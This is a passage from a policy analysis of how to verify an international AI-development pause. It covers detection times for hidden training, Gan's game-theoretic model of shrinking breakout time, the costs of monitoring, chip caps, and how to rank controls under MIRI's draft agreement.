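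Inspectors could not find every site from electricity records alone, so they would have to visit some buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about 30,000 visits a year, similar to the number of workplace safety inspections it carries out now.

These conclusions differ from Koopmanschap and Barten's largely because Parshall considers private groups hiding from a government that can obtain the records of its own utilities. A state running a secret project could withhold or falsify those records. Electricity data therefore works well for a government policing its own companies, but other governments can rely on it only if they can check it independently.

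### How quickly each source could raise an alarm

Most research on verification is about whether inspectors could detect a violation, and much less of it is about how long detection would take. The table gives rough times to a first alarm, none of which comes from catching a real violation of an AI agreement.

| Source | What it could reveal | Time to a first alarm | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
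| Power meter at a declared site | A forbidden training run | Minutes to a day | Simulation |
| Monitoring hardware on chips | Forbidden work on those chips | Close to immediate | Design goal |
| Resident inspectors | Missing chips or changed equipment | Days to weeks | Guess based on nuclear inspections |
| Chip records | Chips that have left a declared site | Up to the time between counts | Arithmetic |
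| Satellite images | A new large site | Perhaps months | Guess |
| Electricity records and visits | Small undeclared sites | Up to two years | Planning target |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Almost any violation | Unpredictable | No estimate |

Power meters have the best-supported detection time. Training uses power in a regular rhythm, about one cycle a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that checks for this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, and at least 87% within a day when the operator used the most effective of eight evasion strategies.

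The five-minute test had a false-alarm rate of 1%. Run 288 times a day, it would set off about three false alarms a day at a compliant data centre. The day-long test is much more practical, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm a day across 1,000 such sites. Kimpson and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger it.

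Chip records can reveal missing chips only when inspectors count the chips. If they count every three months, a state that removes some just after a count has nearly three months before anyone notices. An agreement could set the interval between counts according to how quickly a violator could use the missing chips, much as the IAEA's timeliness goals do for nuclear material.

The longest detection time in the table, two years, is Parshall's target for finding at least one site of a hidden network with 95% probability. If the 500,000-chip project took that long to find, other parties would have about eight months left to respond. A project with 1.5 million chips needs only 1.7 years, so it would already have finished.

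Whistleblowers could greatly shorten this time. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, partly because they have a strong record in other fields and can reveal many kinds of violation. Many people would also have to know about a large secret project. But a government can't control when a leak happens, so relying on one would mean relying on luck.

The time a method takes to detect a violation is easy to confuse with the time needed to set the method up. Scher and Thiergart write that engineers could probably design and test one kind of monitoring hardware in less than two years. That is an estimate of when monitoring could begin, but a method that is ready today may still take months to detect a violation.

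An alarm also has to become a finding that other parties accept. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, notes that a computer check could fail because of cheating, faulty hardware or a mistake in the checking software. Cheating becomes safer if inspectors excuse every failure as a fault, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if they treat every failure as cheating. The post recommends testing the system beforehand to learn the common false alarms and their causes. This would shorten detection time even if the first alarm came no sooner.

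### Confirming, deciding and acting

Once other parties accept that a violation has happened, they have to confirm how serious it is, decide how to respond and act. When American officials assessed how to verify START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, they similarly treated collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks, according to Gan.

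Confirming the extent of a violation is hard because finding one hidden site doesn't show how many others exist or how good the violator's model already is. The extent affects how other parties should respond. They could ask for an unused stock of chips to be handed over, but they may need to stop a training run at once if it is in its last month. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long confirming this would take for AI.

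Governments can decide on a response faster if they settle most of it in advance. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on a series of consequences, starting with measures such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Exit rules can also delay a response. START let either side withdraw only after six months' notice. If the breakout time were 12 months, a similar rule would use up half of it unless the agreement let a state suspend its obligations as soon as another broke them.

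The time needed to act depends on the response:

- **Sanctions** are the easiest response to agree on, but they take time to hurt and don't stop chips from running. They work best early, when the violator still needs to buy equipment or can be persuaded to give up.
- **A resumed programme** offsets the violation by letting the other side develop AI again. It needs staff, chips and plans that are ready to use.
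- **Disabled data centres** stop the violation directly. Inspectors could cut the power at a declared site, but a hidden site may require sabotage or a military attack.

Two countries may be able to sustain a pause for much longer if the leader can restart its programme quickly. In Gan's main example, the pause can last 18.9 months if restarting is instant, but only 14.8 months if it takes one month and 10.9 if it takes two. Gan invented the values for winning and catastrophe, so the example shows only how much a short delay can matter.

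The other side also has to believe that the leader would restart. In Gan's model, restarting makes sense only if the position the leader recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. A government that joined the agreement because it feared losing control of AI might decide that two dangerous projects are worse than one. Restarting is therefore a better response to a violation that threatens the balance of power than to one that risks loss of control.

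Other states could also disable chips remotely. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe, in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware, chips that stop working unless their owner regularly obtains a new digital licence. Rival groups of states could each have the power to refuse licences for much of the other's compute. If licences lasted three months, a chip that went missing could run for at most three months more. This would work only if nobody could remove the licence check, and only on chips built or modified for the purpose. It would not affect older chips hidden before the agreement.

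For hidden sites, Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile or bomb attacks on the data centre. They want states to explain in advance which actions would trigger which response, and to build data centres far from cities. Once the attacker knows where the chips are, an attack may take only days to carry out, but the decision could take much longer because an attack might start a war.

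Resuming an AI programme or bombing a data centre does little to stop small groups that have downloaded a dangerous model. For misuse, response time is mostly the time needed to fix vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous biological materials, or prepare vaccines and other defences.

### What near-real-time verification would change

If every state could detect a violation almost immediately, a violator would gain little by moving first. Aarne and Petrie argue that the violator would have to complete a decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, because its rivals could abandon the agreement as soon as they noticed. In April 2025, they did not consider such a fast move plausible.

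They support this with a simple model of two rival states. Suppose that a state values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the current balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning. A perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep it in the agreement.

A rough calculation shows why. If keeping the current balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0, a state with a 75% chance of winning values breaking the agreement at about 1.13. A 10% risk of catastrophe reduces that to 1.01, so the state has almost nothing to gain. If slow detection raised its chance of winning to 90%, only a risk of catastrophe above 26% would deter it. If fast detection cut the chance to 60%, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.9, and the state would do better to comply even with no risk of catastrophe.

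The claim about hours looks sound for training. Even with 3 million chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes ten days of computing, plus preparation time. The claim is weaker for a state that already has a dangerous model, because using the model in a forbidden way may require no training. It also applies only to chips under continuous monitoring. A state planning to cheat would have more reason to use hidden chips, where detection could still take years.

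Faster detection can also come with a slower response. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only monitor chips with agreements whose chips automatically refuse forbidden work. Automatic refusal makes it harder for a state to break the rules suddenly. But if one state secretly gets around the restriction, its rivals' chips will still be restricted, and the rivals may need a long time to unlock them before they can respond. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect monitoring alone to usually be more stable, as long as nobody can gain a decisive advantage in the time it takes to respond.

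### How much risk of a missed violation is acceptable

No monitoring system will catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. The 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year shows how political that decision is. Both sides knew that inspections could reveal military secrets as well as illegal tests.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random, three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but they can't determine scientifically whether a 45% chance of missing all five tests is acceptable.

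The technical evidence was open to political use. As Daley recounts, a state could muffle an underground explosion, but estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was too much. Supporters stressed how hard the deception would be and what a state would suffer if caught. Both sides had real technical arguments, but neither could prove that its standard was right.

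Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with governments arguing about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. Demanding near certainty could also backfire, because inspectors would need more access. If a state refused it for fear of spying, the refusal would leave more doubt for opponents to cite.

The choice depends partly on whether an agreement is meant to discourage violations or to guarantee that none succeed. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a rational government, but a government that violated the agreement anyway would succeed about two times in three. That risk may be unacceptable to a government that fears human extinction but acceptable to one worried about temporarily losing its lead.

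Joint testing can narrow the dispute. Governments could use it to estimate how large a hidden site their inspectors are likely to miss. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that AI needs much shorter rounds of testing because the technology changes so quickly.

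Breakout time would then show the consequences of accepting that risk. With an endpoint of 10^29 FLOP and efficiency tripling every year, missing a site with 10,000 chips leaves a breakout time of 6.2 years, and missing one with 100,000 chips leaves 4.1 years. A government that needs three years to detect and stop a violation could accept either. With an endpoint of 10^27 FLOP, the breakout times fall to 2.1 years and less than seven months, which are both too short for that government.

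## How breakout time shrinks while an agreement is in force

A government that needs three years to find and stop a violation could accept a breakout time of four years, but the breakout time may soon fall below that. While an agreement is in force, countries keep building data centres and researchers keep finding better methods, so a state that waits before cheating can break out in less time.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has calculated how quickly breakout time shrinks as compute grows. In Gan's model, two rival countries agree to stop improving their AI but keep adding chips.

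### The leader and the follower

In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other. Their progress is measured on a scale from 0, where AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, where it outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

The follower advances partly through its own research, which depends on how many chips it has. It also picks up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, for example by training on the answers of the leader's models. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a lot when the follower is far behind and not at all once it catches up.

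Suppose that the leader stops when the gap is G0, while the follower carries on. Its own research closes an amount a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap G is left:

rate at which the gap shrinks = a + δG

After t months, the gap is:

G(t) = (G0 + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG0/a

u measures diffusion relative to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Catch-up time is a breakout time with an unusual endpoint, the level at which the leader has paused.

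The raw lead is the number of months the follower trails the leader while both countries are advancing, or G0/(a + δG0). Catching up takes longer than the raw lead because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the American raw lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Both figures are judgments, and Gan bases the example on them.

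With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at the start and its own research supplies 20%. After six months the follower has closed 69% of the gap, but it has slowed to 45% of its initial speed, so closing the remaining 31% takes another six months. The 80% estimate is sensitive to the raw lead. It would be 94% for a lead of four months and 58% for a lead of eight.

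### How more chips shorten the catch-up time

Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, so it quadruples every year. Four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that complies doesn't use this capacity to improve its models, but if it cheats later, it starts from the same level with a faster research programme.

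By the formula's rough estimate, doubling a cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts the time to 5.1. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two. The time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because extra chips don't speed up diffusion. If the follower copied nothing, the time would fall to 28% of its starting value in two years, instead of 48%.

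Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal that breakout time is shrinking, because the gap between the models stays the same. A detection standard that was good enough at the start can therefore fail later, even if nobody changes it. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would have two months to spare if the follower cheats on the first day, but would be six weeks too late if it cheats a year later.

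### What monitoring has to cost and what it is worth

Better monitoring can make up for a shorter catch-up time if the two countries are willing to pay for it. Gan uses a simple game to work out how much they would pay. In the game, each government either keeps to the pause or secretly breaks it.

In the game, governments value survival at 1 and control over the outcome at another 4, which the rivals share equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

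| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

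Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month while someone is cheating. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window w, which is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If it does, the leader restarts and both countries race. Cheating is not worthwhile if:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

The left side is the value of complying, and the right side is the average value of cheating. Solving for m gives:

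m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. A shared pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the leader can restart instantly, the follower's catch-up time drops to this critical window 18.9 months into the pause.

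| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for it.

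### Most attempts to cheat would still succeed

The monitoring in this table is just enough to deter a rational government, but it catches only 32% of violations in time to stop them.

To stop nine violations out of ten at the start of the pause, m would have to be ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the level needed for deterrence. This would cost each country 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Even if both countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, 51% of violations would succeed. For an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, where one successful violation could be too many, 18.9 months is therefore much too generous.

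### What moves the date

Gan also changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
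| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | The pause never starts |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The 31.8-month limit then results from the example's assumption of a 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

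Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. If the follower has to match the leader's safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the game's 10% risk, which raises the value of a shared pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. The countries would also have to check the safety research, but the date still improves if this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

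A follower that has equal compute but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could start a pause, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

The real gap between the United States and China may be smaller than six months. When diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the catch-up time is twice the raw lead. If China is three months behind, as the figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest, it would catch up in about six months, which is less than the critical window. With these payoffs, a pause between the two countries would need cheaper monitoring before it could begin. Unreleased American models may make the true gap wider, however.

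### How much depends on invented numbers

The payoffs are the weakest part of the calculation. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the dates change a lot with other plausible inputs. In the scenario that supplies the model's other numbers, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure used in the game. A leader that believed this would not restart after a violation, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause then holds until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

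A lower risk doesn't help either. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, the threat would be believable from the first day, but a pause would be worth only slightly more than a race, so the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

The leader could also cheat, but Gan calculates a response window only for violations by the follower. For violations by the leader, Gan sets the window at 12 months for the whole pause, although the leader's compute grows too. If the leader could win by secretly making 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, that window would shrink faster than the follower's, and the pause would hold only until month 12.4. If the leader needed the full 18 months' worth, the pause would still hold until month 18.9.

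Overtaking the leader would also probably not be decisive. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader after 12 months. It then has nobody left to copy, and its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Even if the leader doesn't notice the cheating and stays paused for all 36 months, it still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The value of 3.2 for successful cheating therefore depends on a temporary lead being worth a great deal, perhaps because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

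That assumption may suit an agreement meant to prevent a race between states. For an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, the final milestone is a better endpoint. At the start of the pause, the follower's breakout time to that milestone is more than 39 months, over three times its catch-up time.

The model also assumes that a secret programme can use all of the follower's growing compute. In an agreement with good monitoring, new chips would go to declared sites, where inspectors would notice forbidden training within days or weeks. A hidden project would have only the chips it started with. Gan's model therefore applies best to a state that openly takes over its own data centres, or to an agreement whose inspectors can't tell what declared chips are doing.

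### Better methods shorten breakout time too

A hidden project with a fixed number of chips still gains from algorithmic progress. Gan's model doesn't treat this separately, because both countries stop capability research when they comply. In practice, other researchers might continue that research and publish their findings. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

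The table uses the formula for hidden projects to show the effect of the lower rate. It assumes 500,000 hidden chips, an endpoint of 10^29 FLOP and a secret team that can use every published method.

| Project starts | Breakout time if efficiency triples every year | Breakout time if it grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |
| After one year | 1.7 years | 4.1 years |
| After two years | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |
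| After three years | 5 months | 2.6 years |

If efficiency triples every year and inspectors need two years to find the project, a state that waits one year before starting could still finish before they find it. A project that leaves its chips switched off for a year finishes only about five weeks later than one that starts at once, yet it is active for 11 fewer months. Chips that are switched off use no power and give off no heat, so inspectors would have much less to look for during the wait.

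Detection gets harder at the same time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that if efficiency triples each year, the size of the chip clusters inspectors must monitor falls by two-thirds each year. Inspectors who had to find sites of 10,000 H100s at the start would have to find sites of about 1,100 two years later, too small for satellites to spot reliably. After about six years, the same training would fit on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. At Barnett's upper rate, reaching that point would take 19 months.

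Progress may also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A jump would give governments less time than steady improvement to notice that their safety margin is disappearing.

### Capping the growth of chips

The most direct way to keep compute from growing is to stop building data centres. Gan's catch-up time falls during a pause only because research capacity grows, so it would stay constant if the stock of chips were fixed.

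The argument for a cap is strongest if an agreement collapses openly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines Plan A, under which the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. Using that estimate, the paper calculates that runaway progress that once would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published methods that regulators had banned as too dangerous, and a violator could start using all of them at once.

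*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a 2026 post by one of the plan's co-authors, argues for building more chips because the extra compute can be used to make AI safer. Models that reason in readable text are easier to monitor than models that reason in internal numbers, but they may need more compute to perform equally well. Chips are also easier to guard than algorithms. To limit the danger from the extra chips, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could easily attack them. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres as it left.

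Forethought doubts that governments would go through with the destruction. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept losing its own data centres too, even though the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. This seems the stronger argument, because the loss would be certain and immediate while the benefit would depend on how fast AI progressed. A cap doesn't require anyone to destroy something valuable during a crisis.

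A cap is more urgent the faster compute would otherwise grow. In Gan's example, compute grows fourfold a year, and the follower's research capacity has about tripled by the time the pause stops holding. Plan A's pause runs from 2035 to 2040, when Plan A projects that compute will grow only 1.3-fold to twofold a year. At the middle of that range, research capacity would take almost five years to triple, about as long as the pause. But Plan A would also raise China's compute from a tenth of America's to more than half, and a follower with more compute catches up sooner.

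A cap would do little about algorithmic progress, the other cause of shrinking breakout time. Barnett does not expect limits on compute alone to slow it dramatically. Forethought would even let AI improve slowly through better software while chips stayed fixed, and accepts that those improvements would probably leak to hidden projects. To protect against both open and hidden violations, an agreement would need to limit research as well as chips, as the draft on superintelligence does. Its drafters also considered scrapping existing chips and factories, which might give a breakout time of a decade or more, but decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

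### Tightening limits on a schedule

An agreement could instead let breakout time fall and require faster detection each year. In Gan's example, if the leader needs two months to restart, inspectors have ten months to find a violation when the agreement begins, 6.6 months after one year and 3.7 months after two. Detecting violations that quickly would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring after two years as on the first day, so the countries should agree in advance on how to pay for it.

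Limits on training compute would have to fall too. If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to hold capability steady. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could avoid repeated changes by monitoring a large share of compute from the start.

A schedule is easier to negotiate than a series of emergency changes because each country knows in advance what it will have to accept. But a schedule relies on a forecast. If another improvement as large as the Transformer appeared, the limits would suddenly be almost two years out of date, so the agreement would also need a way to bring the next reduction forward.

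### Lowering the permitted capability

Under the adjustable limit in *AI breakout time*, an authority could respond to such a jump by ordering the deletion of the best permitted models. This would move everyone's starting point back only if no copies survived. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive, and argues that a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Keeping the limit low from the start is therefore much safer than lowering it later.

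Deletion can also make a race between states less stable. If the leader gave up its best model, and with it a third of its lead, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 9.7. The leader would probably agree only if the follower had to give up a similar amount of progress, and then the leader would have to trust that the follower had deleted its own model.

### Ending the pause earlier

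Shortening the pause would avoid the problem of the shrinking window without new inspections. In Gan's example, a pause of just under 26 months would be short enough. When monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, about 6.9 months of the pause would be left, which is the time the follower needs to catch up. After that, the time left falls faster than the catch-up time, so the leader would restart before the follower overtook it.

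Ending the agreement early leaves less time for safety research. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, about 7% after a shared pause of 24 months and 2.3% after one of 36 months. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches that milestone, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%, so ending early adds much less risk.

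Finke points out that developers that expect an agreement to lapse on a fixed date will use the last months to prepare for a faster restart, so the agreement might need extra restrictions just before it ends. The parties could vote to extend it instead, but at month 26 of this example the follower could catch up in less than six months, so an extension would need stronger monitoring than the original agreement.

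## Ranking the stages of AI development by breakout time

If an agreement needs stronger monitoring as it gets older, negotiators have to decide which stages of AI development to monitor more closely first. They can rank the controls by how many months of breakout time would be lost without each one.

### The removal procedure

An analyst first chooses one violator and one endpoint, because a control that stops a small group may have no effect on a state. The analyst then calculates the margin with every control working, and recalculates it with one control removed at a time, restoring each before removing the next. The control whose removal reduces the margin by the most months ranks highest.

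Some controls lengthen breakout time by leaving the violator with fewer chips, older methods or a weaker model. Others shorten detection or response time, and each month saved this way adds a month to the margin. Controls that lengthen breakout time are harder to rank because their value depends on what else the violator lacks.

In this example, a state runs a secret project and the endpoint is 10^27 FLOP, which would suit an agreement that rolls AI back to well below today's frontier. When every control works, the state has 10,000 hidden chips, can't improve its methods and has no stolen model to build on. Other parties need 24 months to find the project and six to stop it. The table shows, in months, what happens when each control fails.

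| Control removed | What changes | Breakout | Detection | Response | Margin | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95 | 24 | 6 | 65 | |
| Search for hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips instead of 10,000 | 9.5 | 24 | 6 | −20.5 | 85.5 |
| Weight security | A stolen model saves 90% of the compute | 9.5 | 24 | 6 | −20.5 | 85.5 |
| Limits on research | Efficiency triples every year | 25 | 24 | 6 | −5 | 70 |
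| Search for hidden sites | Detection takes a year longer | 95 | 36 | 6 | 53 | 12 |
| Response plan | Response takes six months longer | 95 | 24 | 12 | 59 | 6 |

The chip search and weight security tie because breakout time depends on the compute a project needs divided by the compute it has. Having ten times as many chips shortens breakout time by the same amount as having a model that saves nine-tenths of the work.

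Small changes to the example would break the tie. A project with 100,000 chips is easier to find than one with 10,000, so other parties might find it in 12 months instead of 24. Losing the chip search would then shorten breakout time by 73.5 months, and weight security would rank first. If the stolen model saved only half the compute, losing weight security would shorten breakout time by 47.5 months, and weight security would rank below limits on research.

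Whether the margin stays positive matters more than the exact number of months lost. If this agreement dropped any one of the three highest-ranked controls, the violator would finish before anyone could stop it, while dropping either of the other two would still leave a margin of more than four years. The agreement could therefore spend less on searching for hidden sites, but it couldn't drop limits on research just because they rank third.

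### Why no control has a fixed rank

The ranking above assumes that only one control fails at a time. The next table shows the breakout time, in months, for every combination of the three controls that lengthen it.

| Hidden chips | Weights | Methods stand still | Efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Secure | 95 | 25 |
| 10,000 | Stolen | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 100,000 | Secure | 9.5 | 6.8 |
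| 100,000 | Stolen | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If efficiency triples every year, finding 90,000 of 100,000 hidden chips lengthens breakout time from about seven months to 25. A stolen model that saves 90% of the compute brings it back to about seven months.

The effect of limits on research varies even more. Stopping all improvement in methods adds about 70 months to breakout time if the project has 10,000 chips, but less than three months if it has 100,000, because the larger project finishes before better methods can help it much. If the project has both 100,000 chips and a stolen model, a perfect ban on research delays it by about one day.

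A perfect ban is also unrealistic. If regulators could only halve the rate of improvement, the project with 10,000 chips and no stolen model would need 37 months. The limits would then add 12 months instead of 70, which would still raise the margin from −5 months to +7.

A negotiator who doesn't know which controls will hold could average each one's contribution over every order in which the three could be added. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a shared gain among those who produced it. Here, it is about 35 months each for the chip search and weight security, and 24 months for limits on research. The average is fairer than measuring contributions by removing one control at a time, but a government still has to check that the margin is positive for the combination of controls it expects to have.

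Detection methods interact in the opposite way, because one can often replace another. If inspectors' electricity records and a spy would both reveal a project after 24 months, removing either one alone doesn't delay detection, so the procedure ranks both as worthless, even though removing both could leave the project undiscovered. An analyst therefore has to remove methods that can replace each other as a group, as well as one at a time.

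The procedure also has to cover each way of breaking the agreement. Searching for hidden chips wouldn't stop a state from taking over a declared data centre. With a million chips there, the state could do 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. If a power meter raises the alarm within a day and inspectors cut the power three days later, the margin is 25 days. If inspectors without a meter take 30 days to notice and another three to cut the power, the margin is −4 days. The meter is therefore essential, although removing it wouldn't change the margin for the secret project.

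### How the order changes with the treaty aim

For misuse, the violator is a small group that can't train a powerful model but could run one. Weight security ranks first if a dangerous model exists and only its developer has the weights. Under a three-year agreement that secures those weights and bars developers from releasing equally capable open-weight models, the group would have to wait at least 36 months. If developers could release such models, the group would wait perhaps four months for one to catch up, and if it could steal the private model, it wouldn't have to wait at all.

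Controls on use come next. A developer that fails to notice a dangerous customer at first can still close the account later, but it can't take back stolen weights, and the thieves can remove any safeguards. Limits on chips rank near the bottom because the group needs few chips. If a dangerous model is already available for download, none of these controls can lengthen breakout time, and the money is better spent on defences that shorten response time.

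For loss of control, the ranking depends on how much training the violator still has to do. If most of it remains, the ranking resembles the worked example, with the chip search near the top. If a model can already do most AI research without help, the violator may need only a copy of it and enough chips to run it, so security for model weights and controls on model use rank higher. Chip stocks still matter, because a project with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas.

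MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it did not seem that using existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The drafters wanted an agreement to start before that changed, and they warn that afterwards it would also need more invasive controls on how models are used. METR found in November 2026 that AI was considerably speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that negotiators would now have to include such controls.

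For a race between states, chip stocks usually rank first because the endpoint is a lead, which depends on a state's speed relative to its rival's. In the earlier example with a seven-month American lead, China needed 25 months to gain a decisive lead by breaking a freeze. In Gan's model, a quarter of the compute supports research at half the speed, so a control that left China with a quarter of its chips would double the breakout time to 50 months.

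Removing the chip control would therefore shorten breakout time by 25 months. Removing weight security would shorten it by only 14, because a stolen American model would save China the time needed to catch up but wouldn't help it build a lead. Limits on research matter less in a race if both states can read the same publications, since the United States could use the new methods too once it restarted.

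### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft combines controls on nearly every stage. It bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. People can keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. A violator would therefore start from its best existing model.

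Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the computers of a well-funded university laboratory. At 40% of peak speed and the usual 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, above which the ban applies. The draft's figure is two years because it assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed.

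The same small cluster could break the limit on further training much sooner. It would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or 73 days at the draft's faster rate. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could take a strong open-weight model and train it well past the legal limit within a year. That may not matter much for superintelligence, but it leaves a gap that a group could use to adapt a model for an attack.

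The size limit also depends on the draft's ban on research. If efficiency tripled every year, 16 H100s could match a 10^24 FLOP run that used today's methods in 20 months instead of five years. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the time would fall from about 5,000 years to eight.

To enforce this ban, the two countries would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from banned research. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to make monitoring plausible, though a few people working on an entirely different approach to AI would be harder to monitor.

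The draft's timetable for finding existing chips closely follows breakout time. The table uses the faster rate to calculate how long each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach the ban | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
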